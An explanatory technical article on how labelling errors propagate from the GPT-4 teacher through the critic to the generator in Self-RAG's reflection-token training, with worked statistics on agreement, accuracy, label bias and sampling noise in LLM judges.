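# How Labelling Errors Pass from Teacher to Critic to Generator in Reflection-Token Training

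## What is the labelling chain, and why does it have three models?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up text before it answers. Its retriever searches a large collection, often Wikipedia, for passages related to the question, and its generator, a language model, writes the answer with those passages in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) joined a pre-trained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and found that the combination wrote more specific and more factual text than a strong model using only its parameters.

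Conventional RAG systems often follow a fixed routine of retrieving and then generating, which, according to *SE-Search* (2026), does not let the model decide when to search. Some requests, such as one for a poem about a sunset, need no retrieved passage, and an off-topic passage can make an answer worse. Even when the passage is good, the answer may not agree with it. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addressed these problems by training a model to write short judgements, called reflection tokens, in the middle of its text. The model judges whether it needs a passage at that point, whether the passage it retrieved is relevant, and whether that passage supports the sentence it has just written. Each reflection token is a special item in the model's vocabulary, and the model predicts it in the same way as it predicts the next word. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)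 still teaches readers to implement the method.

Ordinary training text contains no reflection tokens, so someone has to add them. Asai and colleagues did this with a chain of three models. The teacher, OpenAI's proprietary model GPT-4, labelled a small sample. The critic, a much smaller model, learned to imitate those labels and then labelled the whole training corpus. The generator learned from that corpus. A wrong label can enter at any of these steps and pass to the next.

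### The four token types

In the table, x stands for the user's input, y for the model's output and d for a retrieved passage.

| Token type | What the judgement is based on | Possible values | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | x, or x and y | yes, no, continue | Whether to fetch passages now |
| IsRel | x, d | relevant, irrelevant | Whether d helps to answer x |
| IsSup | x, d, y | fully supported, partially supported, no support | Whether d backs the claims in y |
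| IsUse | x, y | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | How useful y is as a response to x |

"Continue" means the model should keep using a passage it already has. Retrieve, IsRel and IsSup apply to one segment of the output at a time, which is one sentence in Asai and colleagues' experiments. IsUse appears once, at the end of the output.

None of the four labels records whether a statement is true. IsSup records only how well the passage supports the sentence. The GPT-4 prompt for it forbids outside knowledge, so "fully supported" is the correct label for a false sentence copied from a mistaken passage. IsUse records whether a response looks helpful and informative, whether or not it is factual. A label is wrong when it doesn't fit these definitions.

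The finished generator uses its own reflection tokens to control search and rank drafts. If the probability of "yes" for Retrieve passes a set threshold, the system searches. The generator then drafts a continuation for each passage. The system adds a weighted sum of critique scores to each draft's score and keeps the highest-scoring drafts. The critique scores rise with the probability of favourable IsRel, IsSup and IsUse tokens, so if the generator has learned these tokens badly, the system can rank a worse draft above a better one.

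### One question through the four stages

One of the training examples that Asai and colleagues print uses a question from the Natural Questions dataset, "When did season 7 of the television series *The Walking Dead* come out?" The question is x, and the dataset's answer, October 23, 2016, is y.

**Teacher labelling.** For each token type, the team drew a random sample of input-output pairs and asked GPT-4 to label them, using a prompt specific to that type. If the *Walking Dead* pair fell into the sample for Retrieve, GPT-4 would receive an instruction to judge whether "finding some external documents from the web" helps to produce a better response, then seven worked examples (such as yes for the capital of France and no for the area of a circle of radius 4), then the new question. It would reply with yes or no and an explanation.

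The team ran GPT-4 at temperature 1, which means the model sampled its replies from its own probabilities instead of always choosing the likeliest one. They threw away replies in the wrong format. This left 46,923 seed labels, with 12,594 for Retrieve (misprinted in the paper as "1,2594"), 19,317 for IsRel, 11,181 for IsSup and 3,831 for IsUse.

**Critic training.** The team pooled the four sets and trained a single critic on them, starting from Llama 2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The training objective is

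$$\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log C_{\theta}(r_n \mid x_n, y_n)$$

where C is the probability that the critic gives to a label, θ stands for the critic's adjustable parameters, and rₙ is the reflection token that GPT-4 chose for the n-th of the N seed items. (The notation is simplified: for IsRel and IsSup the critic needs the passage as well.) In words, training adjusts the critic until the average log-probability it gives to GPT-4's label is as high as possible. If the critic gives that label a probability of 0.9, the item contributes −0.11 to the average; at a probability of 0.1 it contributes −2.30. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula. Where GPT-4 made a mistake, a critic that prefers the right answer pays the penalty.

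**Corpus annotation.** The critic then labelled the full corpus of 145,619 pairs. About 92,000 of these are general instructions with responses, and about 54,000 come from question answering and other tasks that depend on facts. For the *Walking Dead* question, the critic predicted "yes" for Retrieve. An off-the-shelf retriever then searched with both the question and the answer, and the critic labelled whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported the answer. The passage in the printed example is an article on season 7 that gives the premiere date as October 23, 2016. The critic marked it "relevant", marked the answer "fully supported" and gave the response a 5 for usefulness.

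The critic labels a longer answer one sentence at a time. It makes a new Retrieve decision for each sentence, and a selection rule picks one passage when there are several candidates. If the critic predicts that a pair needs no retrieval at all, the pair gets no passage, and its only labels are the Retrieve token and an IsUse token. Every response ends with an IsUse token, so the critic produced about 38 times as many IsUse labels as GPT-4 had supplied.

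**Generator training.** The *Walking Dead* example is now one long string: a Retrieve token, the passage, an IsRel token, the date, an IsSup token and an IsUse token. The generator, which starts from Llama 2 with either 7 or 13 billion parameters, learns to continue such strings. Its objective is

$$\max_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{n=1}^{K} \log G_{\phi}(y_n, r_n \mid x_n)$$

where G is the probability that the generator gives to a piece of text, φ stands for the generator's parameters, K is the number of annotated pairs, and rₙ now stands for all the reflection tokens that the critic put into the n-th pair. The critic's objective covers r alone, whereas the generator has to predict y and r together. If z₁, z₂, … are the successive items of the string, the quantity for one example works out as

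$$\sum_i m_i \, \log G_{\phi}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})$$

with mᵢ equal to 0 for items inside a retrieved passage and 1 for everything else. This is the masking step. The generator reads the passage, because it is part of the preceding text on which later predictions depend, but gets no credit for reproducing it. Every other item counts equally, so a reflection token weighs as much as a word of the answer, and a wrong reflection token weighs as much as a right one.

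### Why a critic stands between teacher and generator

GPT-4 could have annotated the whole corpus, which would have made the critic unnecessary. Asai and colleagues give cost as one reason against this. A one-sentence answer with ten retrieved passages can take 22 judgements: one for Retrieve, ten for IsRel, ten for IsSup and one for IsUse. Even at an average of five judgements per pair, the corpus would have required about 730,000 labels from GPT-4, more than fifteen times the seed data. Human annotation of every segment would have cost even more.

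They also worried about reproducibility, since a company can change or withdraw a proprietary model at any time. They cite *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Newer models have also changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

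The teacher model's withdrawal has since become the more practical obstacle. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on March 26, 2026 and set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June version. By November, the June version was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns. Asai and colleagues released the seed labels with their code, so anyone can still retrain the critic. But nobody can use OpenAI's standard service to have the same teacher label the same items again, which would have been the simplest way to measure how often its labels differ between runs.

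The remaining reason concerns how the generator is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on judgements of its output, a separate reward model must stay in memory to score the output during training. In Self-RAG, the critic's labels are added to the corpus as text beforehand, or "offline". Self-RAG can then train the generator like any other language model, without running the critic alongside it, and the finished generator doesn't need the critic either.

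Because the critic works offline, the labels are final before the generator's training begins. If the critic had labelled the *Walking Dead* date "partially supported", training would have pushed the generator towards that label in all three passes through the data, even though the answer appears word for word in the passage. No later step checks a label against the passage again or sends a doubtful one back to GPT-4. The labels also describe responses that were already in the datasets, not the generator's own, so the critic never labels the kind of mistake the generator will go on to make.

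Asai and colleagues started the critic from the same pre-trained model as their smaller generator, although they could have used any pre-trained model. The two therefore begin with the same knowledge and presumably share some blind spots.

### Terms for label error

Agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference taken as correct. The reference here is careful human judgement unless otherwise stated. A confusion matrix breaks accuracy down by showing, for each correct label, how often the labeller gave each possible label. The invented example below covers 100 sentences that a labeller has marked for IsSup.

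| Correct label | Given: fully supported | Given: partially supported | Given: no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| Partially supported | 12 | 17 | 1 | 30 |
| No support | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal and add up to 79, so accuracy is 79%. Of the 21 mistakes, 16 overstate the sentence's support and 5 understate it. The most common mistake, made 12 times, is labelling a partially supported sentence as fully supported.

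How much harm these 12 errors do depends on what they have in common. They may be random, meaning unrelated to the content of the item. Sampling at temperature 1 produces random errors, because the same question can get a different reply on another try. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Those figures come from other tasks, so they don't give a rate for reflection tokens. Random errors tend to average out over many examples, because they contain no pattern for a student model to learn.

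The 12 may instead be systematic errors, also called bias, which recur on a recognisable kind of item. Perhaps the labeller accepts any passage that mentions the right person, even if it leaves out the date that the sentence gives. A student can learn this as a rule, and more examples will reinforce it. A confusion matrix can show that the errors are mostly in one direction, but somebody has to read the sentences to find out which ones trigger them.

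A student can agree with its teacher more than another student does and still be less accurate. A student that copied every label in the table, including the mistakes, would have 100% agreement with its teacher and 79% accuracy. If another student judged all 100 sentences correctly, its agreement would be only 79%, so choosing between the two by agreement would select the less accurate one.

The only check in the middle of the Self-RAG chain is for agreement. Asai and colleagues tested the critic on held-out GPT-4 labels, which they treated as correct, so the accuracy scores they report measure agreement with GPT-4. They report no check of the labels in the annotated corpus. People checked small samples at the two ends of the chain. Asai and colleagues compared 20 of GPT-4's labels per token type with their own judgement, and annotators examined 50 samples of the finished generator's output.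 If GPT-4 habitually mislabels some kind of sentence, a critic that does the same scores well and copies the error into a corpus of 145,619 pairs. How many of the generator's wrong tokens began as GPT-4's errors, and how many did the later stages add?

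## How accurate are the teacher's labels, and which way do they lean?

Asai and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen GPT-4 labels for each token type against their own judgement. They agreed with 95% of the labels for IsRel and Retrieve, 90% for IsSup and 80% for IsUse.

Twenty items establish little. If a share p̂ of n items agree, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the agreement in the whole set:

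$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The last column of the table applies the range to the full number of seed labels.

| Token type | Same label | 95% interval | Seed labels on which people might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsRel | 19 of 20 | 76–99% | 170 to 4,600 of 19,317 |
| Retrieve | 19 of 20 | 76–99% | 110 to 3,000 of 12,594 |
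| IsSup | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 310 to 3,400 of 11,181 |
| IsUse | 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 310 to 1,600 of 3,831 |

The check is therefore compatible with anything from about 300 doubtful IsSup labels to more than ten times that number. The team would have needed about 380 items per token type to estimate an agreement rate of 90% to within three percentage points. The sample also contained only two disagreements on IsSup, too few to show which way the labels lean. If GPT-4 always mislabelled a kind of sentence that makes up 5% of the data, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of including no sentences of that kind.

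The interval accounts only for sampling error. The authors checked the labels using the same instructions and worked examples that GPT-4 had received. This is a reasonable way to test whether GPT-4 followed the prompt, but it can't reveal a flaw in the prompt itself, which would skew the authors' judgments and GPT-4's labels alike.

### GPT-4o against trained judges

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison for support labels. It uses answers from a 2024 competition for RAG systems run by the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. NIST's trained judges and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than Self-RAG's teacher, labelled whether a cited passage supported a sentence from a system's answer, on a scale with the same three levels as IsSup. In the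 part of the study where the judges did not see GPT-4o's labels, judge and model gave the same label to 56% of the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage.

GPT-4o gave "no support" 1,211 times and the judges gave it 2,338 times. Thakur and colleagues state five of the confusion matrix's nine cells in their text, and subtracting from the totals gives the other four. For example, GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of all pairs "partial support". Of those 35.9 percentage points, 15.1 are pairs the judges labelled "no support" and 11.9 are pairs they labelled "partial support", which leaves 8.9 for "full support". The completed matrix, in per cent of all pairs, is as follows.

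| Human judge | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial support | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| No support | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

GPT-4o gave a higher label than the judge on 30.8% of the pairs and a lower one on 13.2%. Where the judge saw no support, GPT-4o agreed only about 40% of the time, and its commonest label was "partial support". (Rows like this one, combined with the critic's own matrix, would give an estimate of the error after two stages.)

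Some of the 56% agreement is due to chance, since two labellers who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 34% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33.

The 56% agreement in the TREC study is below the bottom of the interval for Self-RAG's IsSup check, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two tests differ in many ways. GPT-4o is a different model, and its prompt contained no worked examples. The TREC sentences came from long answers to open-ended questions and often combine several claims, whereas many answers in Self-RAG's corpus are a name or a date. Asai and colleagues also don't say whether they chose their own labels before looking at GPT-4's. That could matter a good deal, because agreement rose to 72% in the part of the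 TREC study where judges could see GPT-4o's label. The TREC figures therefore can't serve as an error rate for Self-RAG's teacher, but they may indicate which mistakes such a teacher tends to make.

### How far the human reference can be trusted

Even that hint depends on the judges being right. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original judge disagreed, drawn at random from both parts of the study. On the pairs that judges had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original judge 31%, and with neither 18%.

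Many of the judges' mistakes came from careless reading. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the judge marked "no support". Other judges seem to have relied on their memory of a topic instead of the passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and gave "full support", or gave "partial support" to a passage that shared only the sentence's theme. It also confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. These mistakes occur on recognisable kinds of item, so a student model could learn them as rules.

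If the re-judge was always right, and judge and model were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 56% plus 51% of the remaining 44%, or about 78%, and the NIST judges' would be about 70%. The second assumption is generous, since a person and a model can make the same mistake and nobody re-judged the pairs they agreed on. Still, the same GPT-4o labels look 56% accurate when the NIST judges are the reference and about 78% accurate when the re-judge is.

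The re-judging also suggests that GPT-4o may lean toward the middle label more than toward leniency. The new judge gave "full support" to half of the disputed pairs. In the matrix above, GPT-4o gave that label to only 36% of the disagreements and gave "partial support" to 55%. By this person's standard, GPT-4o was often too strict about giving "full support".

A smaller test in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, a 2026 comparison of two ways of answering from research papers, fits that reading. A language model graded 100 cited claims and labelled 40 of them "partial", while two human annotators gave that label to 10 and 3. Part of the disagreement arose because the software had cut the text short before the model read it, for 49 of the 50 claims from one of the two systems. The rest arose because the model drew the line between "supported" and "partial" more strictly. The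 two annotators agreed on 91 of the 100 claims, so people can apply such a scale consistently when the claims are short and the annotators careful.

In the newer TREC results, the model again gives more credit than the judges. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports two support scores for each competing system, one from NIST judges and one from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The score counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The model's score is higher for almost every system, by about 0.13 on average, and one system received 0.49 from the judges and 0.80 from the model. The 2024 matrix implies a gap of 0.11. A tendency to choose the middle label would produce such a gap by itself if a large share of the sentences had no support, because each unsupported sentence labelled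 as partial support would gain half a point.

Upadhyay and colleagues nevertheless call the model a reliable substitute for human judges when the aim is to rank systems, because the two sets of scores put the systems in much the same order. But a critic learns from individual labels. If a labeller overrates every system by a similar amount, the ranking stays much the same, but the critic is trained on inflated labels. Individual labels can also differ when the averages are close. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a student-advice chatbot for groundedness on a scale from 0 to 2. Their averages were 1.67 and 1.63, but their agreement on individual labels (kappa) was only 0.40.

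### Relevance labels

IsRel is easier to judge than IsSup, and its errors lean more consistently in one direction, towards calling passages relevant. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models with three to eight billion parameters judge whether passages were relevant to search queries, and compared the results with TREC's human labels. With two labels, as in IsRel, the models called a passage relevant against the human label in 19% to 45% of cases, depending on the model and the year of the data. They made the opposite mistake in 2% to 11% of cases. With four grades, overrating rose to between 45% and 67%, mostly because the models gave irrelevant passages a middle grade.

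The form of a passage also affected the models' grades. When Yu and colleagues lengthened passages without changing their meaning, the grades of low-rated ones tended to rise, and shortening passages lowered their grades. These errors are systematic, since a student can easily learn a rule that favours long passages.

GPT-4 is far larger than these four models, so their error rates may not apply to it. But stronger models also have trouble judging relevance. In a TREC 2025 task with five grades, the best of 37 automatic and manual entries matched the NIST judges on 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21, and entries based on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 29%. Those grades depended on how many parts of a long request a passage answered, which is much harder to judge than which of IsRel's two labels applies. None of these studies covers Retrieve or IsUse.

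### Errors that come from the prompt

A teacher can follow its prompt and still produce wrong labels. The clearest case is Self-BioRAG, a medical version of Self-RAG that Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. They too used GPT-4 as the teacher, on a sample of about 5,000 instructions. Their prompt for support labels allows "fully supported" only when the output and part of the evidence are "almost identical", and it includes one worked example.

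In the example, a patient reports chest pain during exercise. The output lists angina and heart attack as possible causes, includes advice to see a doctor at once, and mentions an electrocardiogram and a stress test. The evidence is a passage from a survey of whether Americans can recognise the symptoms of a heart attack or stroke. The passage lists chest pain, shoulder pain and shortness of breath, but contains nothing about angina, medical tests or seeking help. The example's label is "fully supported". Its explanation describes the advice as appropriate "given the severity of these conditions", which is a medical judgement from outside the passage, although the same prompt forbids outside knowledge. By the prompt's definitions, the label should be "partially supported".

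Jeong and colleagues took the "almost identical" rule from Self-RAG, where the printed example also breaks it, though less badly. The output in that example lists uses of word embeddings (numerical representations of words), including text classification and understanding synonyms, neither of which appears in the passage. Yet according to the explanation, the passage mentions all of the applications, and the label is again "fully supported".

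The rule and the example could bias GPT-4's labels in opposite directions. It would mark down a faithful paraphrase if it applied the rule literally, but if it imitated the example, it would pass a sentence that shares the passage's subject and adds claims the passage doesn't contain. Neither team reports trying a corrected prompt, so their results don't show which influence was stronger. The 20-item check doesn't show this either, because the people doing it had read the same rule and example.

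Another Self-BioRAG example contains a subtler mistake. It gives the Retrieve label for the sentence "The mechanism of 72T4Cl activation under physiological conditions is not known." The retrieved passage is about ageing in worms and never mentions 72T4Cl. According to the example, no further retrieval is necessary, because the lack of any mention supports the claim that the mechanism is unknown. But that is a factual claim, and a passage on another subject can't confirm it. A teacher that generalised from this example would skip retrieval for statements that something is unknown, even false ones.

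### Neighbouring grades

Some errors arise because the scale has no clear line between two grades. Asai and colleagues found that most of the disagreement on IsUse was between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5. The definitions of these grades overlap. A response earns 5 if it is complete and highly detailed, and 4 if there is room for "minor improvements", which is true of almost any response. Grade 2 covers a response that is "not complete or not relevant to the query", and grade 1 covers one that is barely on topic or irrelevant, so an irrelevant response fits both. The two worked examples printed with the prompt have grades 2 and 3, so GPT-4 saw no example of a 4 or a 5.

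The support scale has a similar weakness, since "partially supported" covers everything from one missing detail to one matching detail. In the TREC matrix, 83% of the disagreements are between neighbouring labels, and the other 17% are between "full support" and "no support". A mistake of one grade usually does less damage than a mistake of two, but it can still be systematic, because each labeller may consistently use its own cutoffs between grades.

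The choice of judge can then greatly change the balance of labels. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares several models' grades of the same clinical claims, each paired with a quotation from a source. Of 1,508 claims written by three OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini graded four as having no support, while xAI's Grok 4.3 graded 101 that way. A critic trained on GPT-5-mini's grades would almost never have seen the lowest label. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that using several judges doesn't settle where the threshold for support should be, because an average of the judges' private thresholds is no more connected to the truth than each threshold was.

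### A preference for OpenAI's own text

In that comparison the milder judge and the writers of the claims were all OpenAI models. This may be a coincidence, but language models sometimes favour text written by themselves or related models, and GPT-4 had many chances to do so in Self-RAG. Three of the corpus's eleven datasets consist of responses from OpenAI models. GPT-4 wrote the 26,168 responses in GPT-4 Alpaca, an older OpenAI model wrote the 25,153 in Stanford Alpaca, and the 13,406 items from ShareGPT are conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Together these are 64,727 of the 145,619 pairs, or 44%. The seed items that GPT-4 labelled were a random sample of the same data.

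Panickssery and colleagues made the best-known case for self-preference in 2024. They had models compare summaries of news articles, and found that a model's ability to recognise its own summaries was correlated with its preference for them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that such results don't separate preference from uncertainty. A model that failed a question is often unsure which answer to it is better, and may pick its own by chance. They replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from a different model, and measured how much less often the judge voted for it. After this correction, about 90% of the self-preference found in four earlier sets of experiments disappeared, and only about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

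Self-RAG's teacher mostly rated text written by related models rather than its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Preference Leakage*. They trained one copy of a small model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Google's Gemini 1.5, then had both larger models compare the two copies. Each judge gave the copy trained on its own answers a win rate that was on average 24% above the mean of the two judges' verdicts. This fell to 9% when the judge was a sibling of the model that had written the training data, and to 3% when it was a more distant relative from the same company. The effect was close to zero when they paired GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3.3 instead, so it isn't universal.

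One measurement by Li and colleagues is close to Self-RAG's circumstances. They collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a related model such as Alpaca or Vicuna. Self-RAG's corpus also includes the Stanford Alpaca and ShareGPT data used to train these two models. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other answer.

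Familiarity may explain the bias. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites evidence that language models rate text higher when they find it more predictable, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting reduced the bias in the model pairs that had shown it most strongly, which fits this explanation.

In these experiments, a judge chose between two answers, whereas Self-RAG's teacher graded one response at a time, so the size of the effect on reflection tokens is unknown. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on matters of taste, so the most exposed of the four labels is probably IsUse, which is based on whether a response "appears" helpful and informative. If GPT-4 gave fluent, well-organised OpenAI text a 5 where a careful person would have given a 4, the critic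 could learn to give that style a 5. IsSup leaves less room for taste because the passage limits the answer.

### One draw per label

The remaining error is random, because GPT-4 sampled its labels at temperature 1. Asai and colleagues don't describe drawing more than one label per item. Suppose the correct grade is 5, and GPT-4 gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 4 a probability of 0.3. It will write the wrong grade 30% of the time, and two runs will disagree 42% of the time. Taking the majority of five draws would cut the error rate to 16%. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely label, it would grade this item correctly every time.

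Repeated sampling with a majority vote only helps if the correct label is the most likely one. If the wrong label has a 70% probability, a majority of five draws is wrong 84% of the time. When the small models that Yu and colleagues tested wrongly called a passage relevant, they typically gave that label a high probability, averaging between 0.87 and 0.99, about the same as when they were right. Sampling such a model again would nearly always return the same mistake. No published test shows whether GPT-4 was as confident in its wrong reflection tokens.

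Sampling noise seems to be the smaller part of the problem. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reviews research showing that language models are often more consistent with themselves than human annotators are when judging relevance. The 20-item check also used labels drawn at temperature 1, so its 5% to 20% disagreement already includes any sampling noise. Noise matters most for borderline items, where GPT-4's probabilities are evenly split and people disagree too.

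GPT-4's written explanations could not keep it from sampling a wrong label. The worked examples put the label before the explanation, so GPT-4 had already output the label when it began to explain it.

The only filter that Asai and colleagues describe at this stage removes replies in the wrong format or with an unknown category name. It would discard "mostly supported", which isn't on the scale, but keep "fully supported" for a sentence that contradicts its passage. The filter may also have left the critic with fewer difficult items to learn from, if GPT-4 was more likely to invent an in-between category when an item was difficult. The paper gives the number of labels kept but not the number discarded, so the size of this effect is unknown.

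## How closely does the critic copy the teacher?

Asai and colleagues held back some of GPT-4's seed labels, trained the critic on the rest, and counted how often it predicted the held-back labels. For comparison, they trained a smaller model, FLAN-3B, on the same data.

| Token type | Llama 2-7B | FLAN-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 93.8% | 85.6% |
| IsSup | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| IsRel | 80.2% | 82.0% |
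| IsUse | 73.5% | 72.1% |

The Llama 2 model is the critic that annotated the corpus. In the main text, Asai and colleagues say it agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time for most token types, but it passed 90% on only two of the four. In the appendix, they give a lower figure of over 80% "in most aspects", which is true of three.

IsUse has the lowest score. Both models often confused grades 4 and 5, the same grades on which the human checkers had tended to disagree with GPT-4. Because the seed items were a random sample of the corpus, the critic should have disagreed with GPT-4 about as often when it annotated the whole corpus, or on about 38,600 of the 145,619 IsUse labels.

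Asai and colleagues don't give the size of the test set. If they held back a tenth of the labels for testing, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for IsUse and 2 for IsRel. FLAN-3B's small lead on IsRel could then be due to chance, but its 20-point deficit on IsSup would be too large to explain that way.

### Copied mistakes count as correct answers

GPT-4 also wrote the test labels, so the critic's score may be higher than its true accuracy. In two recent projects, people also labelled test items, so the results give an idea of how large this gap can be.

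In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used 73,000 labels from GPT-5 to train an eight-billion-parameter model to spot fatal mistakes in how-to instructions. The small model agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of items but with the majority of human annotators on only 80.5%. That was within the range of the large models tested as judges, which matched the annotators on 76.5% to 83.0% of items. Treating agreement with GPT-5 as accuracy would put the small model's error rate at 9.5%, about half the 19.5% measured against the annotators.

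In *SAGE*, Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge relevance in LinkedIn's people search, a task close to IsRel. The model's kappa was 0.81 with its teacher and 0.73 with human judges, only 0.04 below the teacher's own kappa of 0.77 with those judges. But the LinkedIn team had first raised the teacher's kappa from 0.67 to 0.77 over several rounds of clarifying its instructions and correcting mistakes in the human labels. Asai and colleagues describe no such rounds.

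A student's disagreements with its teacher may not be random either. For *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained three student judges on the same GPT-4 labels. Two started from the 7B version of Vicuna and one from DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the size. The students' verdicts had F1 scores of 83 to 85 when compared with one another, but only 64 to 65 when compared with new GPT-4 verdicts, where 100 means identical verdicts. If the students had departed from GPT-4 at random, they would not have agreed with each other so closely. Some of the gap may come from changes in GPT-4, since the new verdicts came from a later version than the training labels. But the result is consistent with students learning the same simplified rules from the same labels.

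### A teacher that varies limits the score

GPT-4 sampled its labels at temperature 1, so even a perfect copy of its judgement could not predict all of them. Suppose GPT-4 gives label k to item i with probability pᵢ(k). The best a critic can do is to choose the likeliest label every time, which gives an expected score of

$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k \, p_i(k)$$

Two independent runs of GPT-4 would agree at the rate

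$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_k p_i(k)^2$$

When GPT-4 gives one grade 70% of the time and another 30%, as in the earlier example, the best possible critic matches its labels 70% of the time and a second run of GPT-4 only 58%. A critic can therefore predict the teacher's labels better than a second run of the teacher can.

The two quantities constrain each other. The sum of the squared probabilities on an item is never more than the largest probability and never less than its square, from which it follows that

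$$A \;\le\; S_{\max} \;\le\; \sqrt{A}$$

If two runs agreed on 90% of items, for example, the highest possible score would lie between 90% and 95%.

Nobody has published A for Self-RAG's teacher. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If A were 70%, the highest possible score would be between 70% and 84%, so the critic's 73.5% on IsUse might be nearly the best possible.

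Consistency also depends on the model and the task. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on a task similar to IsSup, judging whether a summary was consistent with its article. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency on the same scale as kappa, ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When Qwen 3 compared pairs of chatbot conversations instead, it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

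The critic's scores for Retrieve and IsSup limit how inconsistent GPT-4 could have been. The critic matched 93.5% of the IsSup labels, so Sₘₐₓ must be at least that high, apart from sampling error in the test. At most 6.5% of GPT-4's IsSup labels therefore differed from the label it was most likely to give, and two runs would have agreed at least 87% of the time (0.935 squared). The same calculation for Retrieve gives 6.2% and 88%. Random noise was therefore a minor problem for these two token types, but the scores for IsRel and IsUse are too low to rule out a large amount of it.

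Less noise would not make the labels less biased. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model, but hardly affected how severe each judge was on average. A more consistent judge can even be worse. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B repeated its score exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet Llama's scores correlated less well with human ratings.

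### When one label dominates

Plain agreement also makes a critic look better than it is when most items have the same correct label. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether 105 responses described something faithfully. It called all of them faithful and so agreed with the human labels on 102, or 97%. But it missed all three inaccurate responses, and its kappa works out to 0.

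The same percentage can therefore mean quite different things on different data. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the reference labels on 83% of items in two benchmarks, MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but its kappa was 0.44 on the first and 0.65 on the second. (Part of this difference arises because the agreement figure for MT-Bench leaves out ties.)

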